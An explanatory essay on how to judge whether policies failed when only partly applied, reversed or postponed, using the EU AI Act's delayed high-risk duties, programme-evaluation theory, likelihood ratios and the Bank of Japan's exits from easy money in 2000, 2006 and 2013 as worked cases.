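# Judging whether an AI safety measure failed when it was only partly applied or was reversed

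## What "failed" can mean when a measure was brief or incomplete

AI safety measures are the rules, restrictions and promises that governments and companies use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. A government may ban a product, limit who can use a powerful model, or control the export of the chips used to train one. A company may promise to halt development if a model proves too dangerous. Many of these measures are never fully carried out because the people who adopted them weaken, delay or withdraw them, sometimes within weeks. People still argue about whether those measures worked.

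The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. While the delay was still a proposal, Peter Norwood of the advocacy group Finance Watch warned in Euronews (2025) that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased AI model. Suppose this happens in the spring of 2027, and a newspaper reports it as proof that the AI Act has failed. The applicant did go unprotected, but the duties that might have helped did not yet apply to the bank, so the case does not show whether those duties protect applicants once they are in force.

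### Partly applied, reversed, postponed

People use "failed" for measures in at least three different situations:

- Partial application: the measure is in force at less than its intended strength, coverage or duration. A company might put a safety filter on its consumer app and leave it off the interface that it sells to software developers.
- Reversal: the authority or company withdraws or loosens the measure before its planned end, or before its effects were due. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted four weeks.
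- Postponement: the start date moves before the measure has applied to anyone.

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties in its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

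The amendment delayed only part of the AI Act, and it added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The National Law Review warned organisations against treating it as a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe. A single verdict on the Act therefore covers both rules that apply and rules that do not.

These situations can overlap. A government that lifts a restriction after three weeks may have enforced it against only two companies, which makes the measure both partial and reversed. Partial application tends to weaken a measure's effect, which may make the effect hard to see even over several years. A reversed measure may have had its full effect, but too briefly for it to be visible. The only evidence from a postponed measure is what people did because they expected it.

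### Compared with what?

Anyone who says a measure failed is comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the authority had not taken the measure, had kept it, or had applied it in full. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the judgment depends on how one constructs it.

*Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and illustrates it with a firing squad. A captain signals, a rifleman named Bob fires along with the others, and the prisoner dies. To work out whether the prisoner would have lived if Bob had held his fire, one first infers the background conditions from the known facts. Since Bob fired, the captain must have signaled. One then changes Bob's action, but nothing that came before it, and runs the story forward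 again. The captain has still signaled, so the other riflemen still shoot and the prisoner still dies.

People tend to get the middle step wrong when they think about policy. Imagining that a government never restricted an AI model means removing only the restriction, while keeping the alarm that the model caused.

Some invented numbers show how much the choice of counterfactual matters. Suppose that serious incidents with a certain kind of AI model average 0.5 a month, and that a restriction halves the rate wherever it applies. The government manages to cover only 40% of use, which brings the overall rate down to 0.4 a month, and it lifts the restriction after three months. For the year as a whole, the expected number of incidents is:

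- 6.0 with no restriction at all
- 5.7 with the restriction as it actually ran
- 4.8 if the government had kept it all year at 40% coverage
- 3.0 if the government had kept it all year and covered all use

The answer to "Did it fail?" depends on which of three alternatives the restriction is compared with. Compared with no measure, it prevented 0.3 of an incident, too small an effect for anyone to notice. Compared with keeping the measure, lifting it led to 0.9 more incidents. Compared with applying the measure in full, it prevented 2.7 fewer incidents. A critic who says the restriction achieved almost nothing and a defender who says the government should have kept it can therefore both be right, because they are using different comparisons, which they rarely state.

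Keeping the AI Act's start date is also different from applying its duties in full. EU legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. If they are right, duties that started on time in August 2026 would have started without some of the standards, guidance and authorities needed to apply them fully. Someone who thinks the EU should have kept the date has to defend starting the duties under those conditions.

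### A wrong idea or a poor execution

The question of whether an idea is wrong or merely went untried long predates AI policy. It comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes do what their designers hoped. *Unpacking Black Boxes* (Astbury and Leeuw, 2010) traces the interest in what happens inside a programme between its launch and its results to Edward Suchman's 1967 book *Evaluative Research*.

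Suchman (1969), in *Evaluating Educational Programs*, distinguished programme failure, where an activity doesn't change the intermediate process it was meant to change, from theory failure, where that process changes but the desired effect doesn't follow. His example is an obesity clinic that tries to make its patients lose weight in the hope of reducing heart disease. It would be a programme failure if the patients didn't lose weight, and a theory failure if they lost weight but had just as many heart attacks.

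Later usage draws the line slightly differently, which matters for measures that were cut short. Theory failure now usually means that people applied the measure as intended and it did not have the predicted effect. Implementation failure means that they did not apply it as intended, so its theory was not tested. If a clinic runs exactly to plan, with full attendance, and nobody loses weight, Suchman would call that a programme failure. In the newer terms it is a theory failure, because the clinic did what its designers wanted and their expectation about weight was wrong.

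Two links are seldom enough to describe a real policy. In the Global Family Research Project's *Where We've Been and Where We're Going*, Carol Weiss recalled that her 1972 textbook had urged evaluators to build their work around a programme's own assumptions. Her *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* applies this approach to a job-training scheme. Young people have to hear of the scheme, sign up, attend regularly, learn what the trainers teach and then look for work. Decent jobs have to exist nearby, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay. The evaluator has to find out where this chain breaks. A restriction on who can use an AI model also depends on a chain of steps. The company must identify the users whom the rule excludes, shut them out, and keep them from coming back under another name. Those users must also not switch to an equally capable rival model.

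Health researchers use the term "type III error" for blaming a programme's design when the programme was not delivered as intended. The name extends type I error (seeing an effect that is not there) and type II error (missing one that is). *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions in health and social care* (Hasson, 2010) cites Dobson and Cook, who found that only one in twenty participants in a programme for ex-offenders had received it as described. Even if the programme had ended reoffending among those participants, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only about a twentieth, so a study that measured only outcomes would have reported that the programme does not work.

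Hasson also describes a framework for checking how closely delivery matched the plan in content, frequency, duration and coverage. These apply fairly easily to AI measures, where they become whether the rule was enforced as written, whether enforcement was steady, how long it lasted, and what share of users or companies it reached. A measure can fall short on any one of these even when the others look fine.

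Even a measure delivered as planned can show no effect for reasons other than a bad theory. Chen, another evaluation theorist, points out that the treatment may have been too weak, or the measurement not sensitive enough to detect its effect. Both are plausible for AI measures, where serious incidents are few and may not be counted consistently.

This reasoning can become an excuse, because if evaluators blame every disappointing result on implementation, they can never conclude that a theory was wrong. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, raised this objection against Suchman, arguing that when a programme does not change the process it was meant to change, that is itself a reason to doubt the theory behind it. One of their examples is a Florida county that set up a scheme to coordinate services for patients leaving state mental hospitals. After two years, evaluators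 compared its patients with those of a similar county that had no coordinator.

| | County with the scheme | County without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received services from community agencies | 71.9% | 91.7% |
| Patients whose first contact came within a month of discharge | 36.3% | 81.3% |
| Patients who went back to hospital | 46.9% | 38.5% |

One can call this an implementation failure, since the patients did not get the planned coordinated care. But the plan's central assumption was that a coordinator would bring patients and services together, and the scheme did worse at this than having no scheme at all. Chatterjee and colleagues allow for both readings. They suggest that the referral process may have broken down, but they also take the result as support for theories that trace mental illness to social conditions.

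The objection has some force in AI policy. A restriction that companies can always evade, or that governments always abandon under commercial pressure, is defective as a practical policy, even if its reasoning about full enforcement is sound. It might still reduce harm if someone enforced it, so anyone deciding whether to try again with better enforcement needs to know about both the practical defect and the likely effect of enforcement.

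### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

A measure's lag is the time between applying it and being able to see its effect. We can learn very little about whether a measure worked by judging it before the lag has passed. Even after that, the result can depend on when the measure is studied. In Weiss's account of a San Diego welfare-to-work programme, about 6% more of the participants than of the control group had jobs after two years, and policy circles celebrated. A follow-up at five years found that some of the gap had closed.

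When a final outcome takes a long time to appear, evaluators can look at an intermediate outcome, an early link in the causal chain that should change first. *Using natural experimental studies to guide public health action* notes that evaluators judge stop-smoking services by whether people quit, without waiting for the effect on lung cancer. For an AI restriction, the early links might be the number of excluded users who still get through, or the number of dangerous requests that the model refuses. *When is a Program Ready for Rigorous Impact Evaluation?* (2015) argues that evaluators should state beforehand what the intermediate outcomes should be if the programme is working, and measure the final impact only once the programme has met them. A trial that is far too short to measure the final impact can often still test the intermediate outcomes, though success there shows only that the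 early links held.

Expectations make it harder to tell when a measure's effects began. An announcement effect is a change in behaviour that comes from expecting a measure or its reversal. A bank that expected the AI Act's duties in August 2026 might have started checking its loan model for bias in 2025 and dropped the work that November, when the proposal to delay became public. The duties would then have had an effect before they applied, and lost it before anyone formally postponed them. Comparing the months just before and after August 2026 would miss both changes.

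A deeper difficulty is that governments usually start and stop measures in response to conditions that also affect the outcome. Balke and Pearl use taxes as an example. The usual way to predict the effect of a tax rate is to average what followed in past periods with that rate. This works only if past governments set the rate without regard to anything else that affects the outcome. In practice they raise and lower taxes in response to the state of the economy, so the average mixes the effect of the tax with the effect of the conditions that led to it. Balke and Pearl distinguish this problem from the economist Robert Lucas's better-known warning that people change their behaviour once they become aware of an intervention. The problem they describe would remain even if nobody noticed the policy.

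The most important case here is an endogenous reversal, in which the conditions that bring about the reversal also affect the outcome. Imagine a regulator who lifts a restriction on an AI model after two unusually quiet months. Incidents then return to their normal level, as they would have done anyway, but it looks as though lifting the restriction caused the rise. Or the regulator lifts the restriction because use of the model has spread too far to police. The spread also increases incidents, so the reversal again looks like the cause. The bias can also run the other way. If the regulator lifts the restriction because the company has fixed the worst faults in its model, incidents will fall afterwards, and the restriction will look pointless.

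Difference-in-differences removes part of this problem by comparing the change in a group subject to a measure with the change over the same period in a similar group that was not. If incidents fall from 12 to 8 a year in a country that restricts a model, and from 12 to 9 in a neighbouring country that does not, the estimated effect of the restriction is one fewer incident a year (the first country's fall of four minus the neighbour's fall of three). The method assumes that incidents would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the measure. The comparison is unreliable if the restriction drives users across the border, or if the government lifted it because of something happening only in that country. Switching a measure on and off allows further comparisons within a single country, as long as its effects do not carry over into the periods when it is off.

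### Two incidents in three months

The restriction from the earlier example shows how much partial application and lag can weaken a verdict. Serious incidents again average 0.5 a month without it, but this time nobody knows whether it works, meaning whether it halves incidents wherever it applies. The government tries it for three months, and two serious incidents occur. Critics point out that this is more than the 1.5 expected with no restriction.

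The tool for weighing such a record is the likelihood ratio, which states how much more probable the evidence is if the measure works than if it does not. A ratio above 1 counts in the measure's favour and a ratio below 1 counts against it. At exactly 1 the evidence is worthless. If incidents occur independently of each other and at a steady rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them when the expected number is m:

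P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

If the restriction does nothing, m is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability of exactly two incidents is e^(−1.5) × 1.5² / 2, or 0.251. If it works, covers all use and takes effect on the first day, m is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the probability is e^(−0.75) × 0.75² / 2, or 0.133. Dividing 0.133 by 0.251 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.53. Two incidents are therefore weak evidence against the restriction, lowering the probability that it works from 50%, for someone who started there, to about 35%.

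Now suppose that the restriction covered only 40% of use. A working measure then lowers the rate to 0.4 a month, so m becomes 1.2 and the ratio rises to 0.86. If the effect also starts only in the third month, m is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, which is barely distinguishable from 1.5, and the ratio is 0.96.

| | Expected incidents | Probability of exactly two | Likelihood ratio for two incidents | Likelihood ratio if there had been none |
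|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure does nothing | 1.5 | 0.251 | | |
| Works, all use, from the first day | 0.75 | 0.133 | 0.53 | 2.12 |
| Works, 40% of use, from the first day | 1.2 | 0.217 | 0.86 | 1.35 |
| Works, 40% of use, from the third month | 1.4 | 0.242 | 0.96 | 1.11 |

Every row has the same record of two incidents in three months. The rows differ in their account of how the government applied the measure, which determines whether the record is weak evidence against the restriction or almost no evidence. The person who started at 50% ends at 46% if coverage was partial, and at 49% if there was also a lag.

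The dates of the incidents can add a little information that the total leaves out. If both incidents happened in the first two months, before any effect was due, they have no bearing on the question. The third month, the only one that tests the measure, then had no incidents, and the ratio is 1.11, very slightly in the measure's favour. If both happened in the third month, the ratio is 0.71.

A longer trial helps less when coverage stays low. If the restriction ran for two years and twelve incidents occurred, matching the old average, the ratio under full application would be about 0.10, which is fairly strong evidence that the measure does not work. At 40% coverage the ratio would be 0.76, which is weaker evidence against the measure than the three-month trial provides under full application.

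This calculation makes a verdict look easier to reach than it is, because it treats the old average as known. With events this rare, the true rate before the trial might easily have been 0.3 or 0.8. The count would be even less informative if incidents came in clusters, for example because one method of misuse spread online.

Weak evidence of failure is not evidence of success. A ratio of 0.96 is still below 1, and it leaves people believing roughly what they believed before. Three months without an incident would also have been weak evidence, as the last column of the table shows. With 40% coverage and an effect that starts in the third month, it would have raised an even chance that the restriction works to about 53%, though supporters would surely have called the restriction a success.

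## The Bank of Japan's early exits from easy money in 2000 and 2006

The Bank of Japan began an emergency policy in 1999 and ended it after eighteen months, then began a larger one in 2001 and ended it in 2006. Economists still disagree about whether either policy worked and whether the Bank stopped too soon, even though inflation and output are easier to track than serious AI incidents. Statistical offices publish these figures every month or quarter, and economists have long studied the effects of changes in central bank policy.

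### Easing when interest rates are already at zero

A central bank normally fights a slump by cutting the interest rate at which commercial banks lend to each other overnight. Other borrowing then becomes cheaper, firms and households spend more, and prices tend to rise. Borrowers respond to the real interest rate, the rate they pay minus the inflation they expect. Japanese prices were falling by the late 1990s, and someone who borrows at 0% and expects prices to fall by 1% a year pays a real rate of 1%. The Bank of Japan could not offset this by cutting the overnight rate far below zero, since people would rather hold cash than lend at a loss.

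The Bank of Japan had two tools left. The first was a promise to keep the overnight rate at zero for a long time, even after the economy improved. The interest rate on a five-year loan depends partly on what lenders expect the overnight rate to be over those five years, so a promise they believe lowers long-term rates straight away. It may also raise the inflation people expect.

The second was quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates reserves on a large scale, mostly by buying bonds, when interest rates are already near zero. Reserves are the deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank. When the central bank buys a bond from a commercial bank, it pays by adding to that bank's reserves, which leaves the bank with more idle money than it needs. Ito (2004), in *Inflation Targeting and Japan*, quotes a 2003 speech by Toshihiko Fukui, then the Bank's governor, who hoped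 people would move this money into assets with better returns, raising asset prices and stimulating the economy. Fukui added that there had been little sign of this so far.

### The two exits

The Bank cut the overnight rate to almost zero in February 1999. Two months later, Governor Masaru Hayami pledged to keep it there "until the deflationary concern is dispelled", but he did not say which price index he meant or what reading would satisfy the pledge. The Bank supplied only enough reserves to hold the rate at zero, so Hayashi and Koeda (2019), in *Exiting from quantitative easing*, do not count this first episode as quantitative easing.

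On 11 August 2000 the Bank raised the rate to 0.25%. The government had asked the Bank's policy board to postpone the vote, but the board refused by eight votes to one and approved the rise by seven to two. The economy peaked in October, then went into recession. The Bank reversed the rise in February 2001, and on 19 March it returned to zero rates and began quantitative easing.

This time the Bank's promise was more specific. It would keep the policy until consumer prices, excluding fresh food, were "stably" no lower than a year earlier. It first aimed for 5 trillion yen of reserves, about 1 trillion more than commercial banks were required to hold, and had raised the target to 30–35 trillion by January 2004. On 9 March 2006 it declared the condition met. It kept the overnight rate at zero while it ran down the reserves, then raised the rate to 0.25% on 14 July. It later raised the rate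 to 0.5% and did not cut it until October 2008, during the global financial crisis, as Shibamoto, Takahashi and Kamihigashi (2023) recount in *Japan's monetary policy*.

The table gives inflation and output around each turn. The figures for August 2000 are Ito's and the rest are Hayashi and Koeda's. Potential output is an estimate of what the economy could produce using its workers and equipment at a normal rate.

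| The Bank's decision | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| February 1999: zero rates | −0.1% on average until July 2000 | 3.0% below potential on average until July 2000 |
| August 2000: rate rise to 0.25% | Still negative | Growth of 3% in 2000 as a whole, with a peak in October |
| March 2001: zero rates and quantitative easing | −0.4% on average until June 2006 | 2.2% below potential on average until June 2006 |
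| March 2006: end of quantitative easing, zero rates kept | 0.1% | 0.7% below potential |
| July 2006: rate rise to 0.25% | 0.2% | 0.9% below potential |

### How much harm did the 2000 rise do?

Ito calls the August 2000 rate rise a costly mistake. Prices were still falling and were forecast to keep falling for at least another year. Technology shares had already crashed in Japan and the United States, and the US economy was slowing. In its minutes, the board justified the decision by citing company profits and investment, and the passage that Ito quotes does not mention prices. Many board members, including Hayami, thought that deflation was harmless if it came from cheap imports and new technology. Ito points out that the condition the Bank adopted in March 2001 would have ruled out the rise, and he takes this as a tacit admission of error.

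The bond market provides some evidence of harm. *The Difficulty of Discerning What's Too Tight* (Kuttner and Posen, 2004) identifies five "deflation scares" between 1996 and early 2003, periods when long-term bond yields fell and stayed down although the Bank was not cutting its own rate. Such a fall suggests investors expect lower inflation. One of the scares ran from September 2000 to February 2001, almost exactly the time between the rate rise and its reversal.

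This is suggestive, but yields would also have fallen if investors expected a US slowdown to hurt Japan. Scares evidently also happen without a rate rise. Two of the others coincided with bad news from the Asian financial crisis, and Kuttner and Posen could not find a clear cause for the one in 1996.

The August 2000 rate rise may have been a bad decision that caused only a small part of the damage that followed. The US downturn was already visible by then, which makes the decision look worse. But the downturn would have hurt Japanese exports and investment whatever the Bank did, so the Bank is to blame for less of the recession.

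The timing also suggests that the August 2000 rate rise was not the main cause of the downturn. Shibamoto and colleagues used movements in interest-rate futures around the Bank's meetings to identify unexpected changes in its rate, then estimated their effects. They found that output reaches its lowest point about two years after a rate rise, and that prices hardly move for the first year and a half. Japan's economy peaked only two months after the August 2000 rise.

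Their estimates still suggest that the rise did some harm. They use a logarithmic scale for the interest rate, which gives small changes near zero a lot of weight. On that scale, an unexpected rise from zero to 0.25% would lower output by nearly 3% of potential at the worst point. The true effect in 2000 was probably much smaller, because the Bank had been hinting at the rise since the spring and reversed it within seven months. The size of the estimate also depends on the choice of scale, which is hard to check with so few rate changes near zero.

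### An exit that people see coming

Hayami's hints of an exit may themselves have weakened the zero-rate policy while it was still in force. Much of such a policy's effect comes from what people believe about future rates, so an expected exit weakens it.

If lenders expect the overnight rate to stay at zero for two years, they will charge a firm about 0% on a two-year loan, ignoring their margin. If the firm expects prices to fall by 0.5% a year, its real rate is 0.5%. If the governor then starts to talk about good news, lenders may come to expect an overnight rate of 1% in the second year and charge about 0.5%, the average of the two years. The firm may also conclude that the Bank is not serious about ending deflation, and expect prices to fall by 1% a year. Its real rate would then be 1.5%, three times what it was, even though the overnight rate is still zero.

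A zero-rate policy is only partly applied if people expect it to end soon, even though it looks fully in force to anyone who checks only the overnight rate. Disappointing results would then be weaker evidence about what zero rates can do when people believe they will last. Japan's first experiment looks somewhat like this. The board was already citing the side effects of zero rates in September 1999, and by June 2000 Hayami was often saying that the policy could and should end soon.

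The rate rise may also have weakened the Bank's next promise. Kuttner and Posen describe the rise as a contradiction of the Bank's earlier commitment, which would have given investors a reason to doubt the one that replaced it. Board members added to the doubt by repeatedly saying in public that adding reserves would probably do little. Kuttner and Posen found no evidence that the Bank's quantitative measures affected long-term bond yields. Their explanation is that investors did not expect these measures to change future interest rates or inflation.

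Fukui tried to repair this after he took over in 2003. He indicated that zero rates would last a long time, and explained that the Bank would keep them while current inflation was below zero, even if it expected positive inflation later. Since monetary policy takes time to work, this meant accepting some inflation in the future. In October 2003 the board also tightened the exit condition. Inflation would have to be at zero or above for a few months, and many board members would have to forecast that it would not turn negative again.

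The argument that an expected exit weakens a policy is sound, but Japanese data from this period do not show how large the loss was. If beliefs about future rates were driving the economy, long-term interest rates should help to predict output and inflation. Hayashi and Koeda tested this by adding measures such as the gap between long and short rates to their model, and found no significant effect up to 2012.

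### Three verdicts on 2006

Some people conclude that quantitative easing had never mattered, because the exit of 2006 did not lead to a quick recession. Greenwood (2017), in *The Japanese Experience with QE and QQE*, argues that the policy cannot have been providing much stimulus if removing it did so little harm. As evidence, Greenwood notes that the Bank's balance sheet shrank from 152 trillion yen to 114 trillion between March and the end of June 2006, which undid five years of expansion in three months. Share prices fell by 16% between April and June but had passed their April peak by the following February. Apart from two quarters, the economy kept growing until early 2008.

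Greenwood, the chief economist of the investment firm Invesco, blames the way Japan carried out quantitative easing. The Bank bought its bonds mainly from commercial banks. A bank that sells a bond exchanges it for reserves, whereas a household or company that sells one receives a bank deposit that it can spend. From 2001 to 2006 the monetary base (cash and reserves) grew by 70%, but the broader stock of money that includes deposits stayed on much the same path, and bank lending fell by almost 10%. Greenwood thinks a version that bought from households and companies would have a much better chance of working.

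The before-and-after comparison is weak evidence because the reversal was endogenous. The Bank ended the policy when the economy was improving, so growth was likely to continue for a while even if the exit did some harm. The overnight rate also stayed at zero until July, so the months from April to June show what happened when the Bank withdrew reserves, but provide little evidence of what would have happened if it had raised rates as well.

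Other assessments of the policy's strength vary. *An Analysis*, which used a model of the whole economy, concluded that quantitative easing from 2001 to 2006 had been effective. Makoto Sakurai, a member of the Bank's board, looked back over three decades of easy money in *An Essay on Japan's Monetary Policy* (Sakurai and Kimata, 2020). He and Kimata thought easing had probably achieved much less than expected, and asked whether there had been enough of it. The Bank's 2024 review, which mainly covered the much larger easing that began in 2013, judged that such policies could not replace ordinary changes in interest rates, as Kihara and Yamazaki (2024) reported in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*.

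A second verdict is that the policy was working and the Bank stopped too soon. Greenwood accepts that this is arguable, since share prices rose by 57% in the year before the exit and output had been growing steadily. But this view is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because ending a policy early does little harm if it was hardly having any effect. Koichi Hamada (2019), an economist who was advising Japan's prime minister, argues in *Koichi Hamada argues that reversing expansionary policies too quickly is riskier…* that withdrawing easy money too fast is far more dangerous than keeping it too long. He was writing about the easing of the 2010s, but the same reasoning would favour waiting in 2006.

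The Bank maintained that it had kept its promise. In March 2006 it pointed out that inflation had turned positive and the shortfall in output was narrowing, and said it expected inflation to stay positive. The data available at the time supported this better than later data do. *Exiting from QE* (Hayashi and Koeda 2014), an earlier version of their study, reports that inflation in March 2006 was about 0.5% on the price index then in use, but only 0.1% after statisticians updated the index's base year. On the revised index, inflation was −0.1% in April and zero in May, which makes it hard to say that inflation was "stably" at zero or above. The revised series came out in August, after the Bank had raised rates.

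So the Bank may have judged its condition reasonably, even though it was barely met, if at all. Figures for output are even less reliable. Kuttner and Posen show that estimates of Japan's potential output change greatly with the method and with whether they use only the data available at the time. Economists who applied similar interest-rate rules to Japan in the 1980s and 1990s disagreed about whether policy had been too tight or too loose, largely because they measured potential output differently.

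### A model in which the Bank decides when to stop

Hayashi and Koeda deal with the problem of endogenous reversal by making the Bank's decision part of their model. It tracks inflation, output, the overnight rate and reserves. Each month has four steps:

1. Inflation and output respond to the previous month's conditions, including the overnight rate and reserves, and to random shocks. They respond differently depending on whether the Bank was easing in the previous month.
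2. The Bank works out what interest rate a Taylor rule would recommend. This is a formula that raises the rate when inflation or output is higher.
3. The Bank decides whether to ease. If it is not easing, it starts only when the recommended rate is at or below the floor of about zero. If it is already easing, it stops only when the recommended rate is above the floor and inflation over the past year has also reached a threshold.
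4. If it is not easing, the Bank sets the recommended rate. If it is easing, it keeps the rate at the floor and chooses how many reserves to supply.

The inflation threshold in the third step represents the Bank's promise. Since nobody knows exactly what the Bank would accept, the threshold varies randomly from month to month, with an estimated average of 0.53% and a standard deviation of 0.33. The probability that an inflation rate of π passes the test is

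P(pass) = Φ((π − 0.53) / 0.33)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For March 2006 this gives about 46% with the inflation figure that the Bank had at the time, and only about 10% with the revised one. The threshold estimate is imprecise, but the gap between those two results shows how much a data revision can change one's view of whether the Bank stopped early.

The model also suggests that quantitative easing worked. Increasing reserves by about 10% of GDP from their February 2004 level raises output by about 0.5% in the next month and 1.4% after ten months. Inflation rises too, but the effect fades quickly.

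To estimate the effect of an exit in a given month, Hayashi and Koeda keep everything up to that point the same, including that month's inflation and output, and change only the Bank's action, as in Balke and Pearl's firing squad example. They then simulate the next five years 10,000 times with the exit and 10,000 times without it, and compare the averages. In every simulation the Bank keeps following its rule, so it can resume easing after an exit, or exit later if it hasn't already. They call an exit expansionary if it raises output over the five years as a whole, and contractionary if it lowers output.

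| Month in 2006 | Reserves, % of GDP | Inflation | Output relative to potential | Effect of an exit in that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4.2 | 0.1% | −0.7% | Contractionary |
| April | 2.6 | −0.1% | −0.4% | Almost expansionary |
| May | 1.6 | 0.0% | −0.7% | Expansionary |
| June | 1.4 | 0.2% | −0.4% | Expansionary |

Ending easing has two opposing effects. It removes reserves that were supporting output. By the model's estimates, this would lower output by about 0.7% in the first month after a March exit, but by only 0.2% after a June exit, because the Bank had already withdrawn most of the reserves by then. However, output and inflation in the model tend to be higher when the Bank is not easing, even with the other variables held equal. For output, the difference was about 1.1 percentage points a month in June 2006.

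This benefit lasts only until the Bank resumes easing, and it depends on the state of the economy. In Hayashi and Koeda's example, long-term growth is zero. If inflation is 2% and output is at potential, an exit is contractionary because the Bank raises rates quickly in response to the inflation. If inflation is zero and output is 2% above potential, an exit is expansionary. In both cases, the Bank has less than a 10% chance of getting through the next year without returning to zero rates.

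The lack of visible damage that summer, after the exit, fits both Greenwood's explanation and the model's. Greenwood concludes that quantitative easing had never done much. In the model, it had raised output considerably, but by June there was little left to remove, and the change of regime helped the economy.

The estimated benefit of exiting is the least secure part of the model. The model estimates it by comparing months when the Bank was easing with months when it was not, and the easing months include the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis and the 2011 earthquake. If output was weak in those months for other reasons, the estimate may attribute to the exit a benefit that came from the absence of a crisis. Hayashi and Koeda tested for a similar problem in their estimates of the effects of interest rates and reserves, but that test did not cover exits. When they measured potential output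 differently, the effect of reserves was no longer statistically significant, although the benefit of a June exit was significant. The 2014 version of their paper found the July exit expansionary, without the contrasting result for March.

The model gives no estimate for the exit of 2000, which ended a different kind of episode that lasted only seventeen months in the data. It does not quite cover the decision of March 2006 either. In the contractionary exit in the table, the Bank abandons zero rates and removes all the excess reserves at once, but in March 2006 it announced a gradual withdrawal and kept the overnight rate at zero until July. Judging that decision would require comparing it with keeping the full reserves in place through the spring and summer. The June result does not provide that comparison because the Bank had already withdrawn most of the reserves by then.

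## Japan's easing after 2013 and the dispute over whether it tested the theory

Many economists think the Bank of Japan stopped easing too soon in 2000 and 2006. That criticism is hard to make of its next attempt, which began in April 2013 and lasted eleven years. The complaint about this attempt is that the easing never became strong enough to test the theory behind it.

### The programme and what followed

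On 4 April 2013, a few weeks after Haruhiko Kuroda became governor, the Bank of Japan promised to raise inflation to 2% in about two years. Its *Introduction of the "Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing"* (2013) sets out the plan. The Bank would roughly double the monetary base, from 138 trillion yen at the end of 2012 to 270 trillion at the end of 2014. It would also raise its government bond holdings from 89 trillion yen to 190 trillion, and buy bonds with an average of about seven years left to run instead of just under three.

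The Bank of Japan expected this to lower the real interest rate in two ways, which it explained two years later in *Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing*. A firm promise, backed by a great deal of new money, would lead people to expect higher inflation, and the bond purchases would push down long-term interest rates.

Takahide Kiuchi, one of the nine board members, voted against continuing the programme for as long as the target required. He also wanted to drop the two-year deadline and treat those two years as a period of intensive easing.

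The Bank missed the deadline and enlarged the programme. In October 2014 it raised the pace of its bond purchases to about 80 trillion yen a year, and its total assets eventually reached around 90% of GDP, according to VoxEU's *Super-easy monetary policy and reflating Japan's economy*. In January 2016 it announced an interest rate of −0.1% on some of the reserves commercial banks held with it. That September it began to steer long-term interest rates directly. The Tokyo Foundation read this as close to an admission that the Bank had to give up its short-term target.

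Prices stopped falling, but inflation stayed low. In June 2018, five years into the programme, The Japan Times (2018) put it at around 0.1%, excluding food and energy. Inflation passed 2% only in 2022, after import prices had jumped. Excluding fresh food, it peaked at 4% in December 2022 and January 2023, according to *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy* (Himino, 2025). When Kuroda left office in April 2023, he said the easing had been effective enough to end deflation. He blamed the missed target on a long-standing belief that prices and wages do not rise, according to ADBI's *Bank of Japan's unconventional monetary easing brings global recognition*.

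In April 2014 the government raised the consumption tax from 5% to 8%, which makes it hard to judge how the easing affected inflation in its early years. If a shop passes on the whole increase, the price of a taxed item rises by 1.08 / 1.05 − 1, or about 2.9%. Annual inflation therefore jumped, then fell back a year later when the comparison month also included the higher tax. Anyone who looked only at headline inflation in the summer of 2014 might have thought the Bank of Japan had succeeded. A Bank official had warned in a June 2013 speech that analysts should separate the tax's temporary effect from that of the easing.

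The tax rise's effect on output is harder to separate out, because households that know a tax rise is coming buy cars and appliances early, then spend less once it arrives. Growth figures therefore probably overstated the effect of the easing before the tax rose in April 2014 and understated it afterwards.

### A prediction marked as confirmed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI and decision theory and is not an economist, used Japan as the opening example in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), his book about when an outsider can know better than the experts. Before 2013 he had come to trust economics bloggers, notably Scott Sumner, who argued that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Yudkowsky suggested that this mistake had cost Japan "trillions of dollars of real economic growth". He treated the 2013 programme as a rare case of a government trying what he had recommended. He wrote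 that real GDP had been falling before the programme and grew by 2.3% immediately afterwards, and he took this to show how far below capacity a lack of money had kept the economy.

In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) checked this against official data. Apart from the fall in the global financial crisis, real GDP had not been declining before 2013. It grew by about 2.0% that year, but Barnett saw no significant change in its trend after Kuroda arrived. He also saw little effect on unemployment, and inflation stayed below target until 2022. An early reader of *Inadequate Equilibria* had also doubted that Japan's earlier record was so bad, noting that GDP per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, against 2.0% in the United States.

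Barnett thought the Bank had been right to create more money, and that doing so had plausibly raised real output a little for several years. But he objected to the claim that events had confirmed a loss in the trillions.

A commenter on Barnett's post concluded instead, from the same data, that Japan had provided no clear test. If Yudkowsky thought Japan needed money loose enough to produce real inflation, and inflation hardly rose, then the Bank never carried out the policy he favoured. On this reading, Yudkowsky should have marked his prediction "N/A, antecedent not met" instead of true, though the old policy may well have cost trillions.

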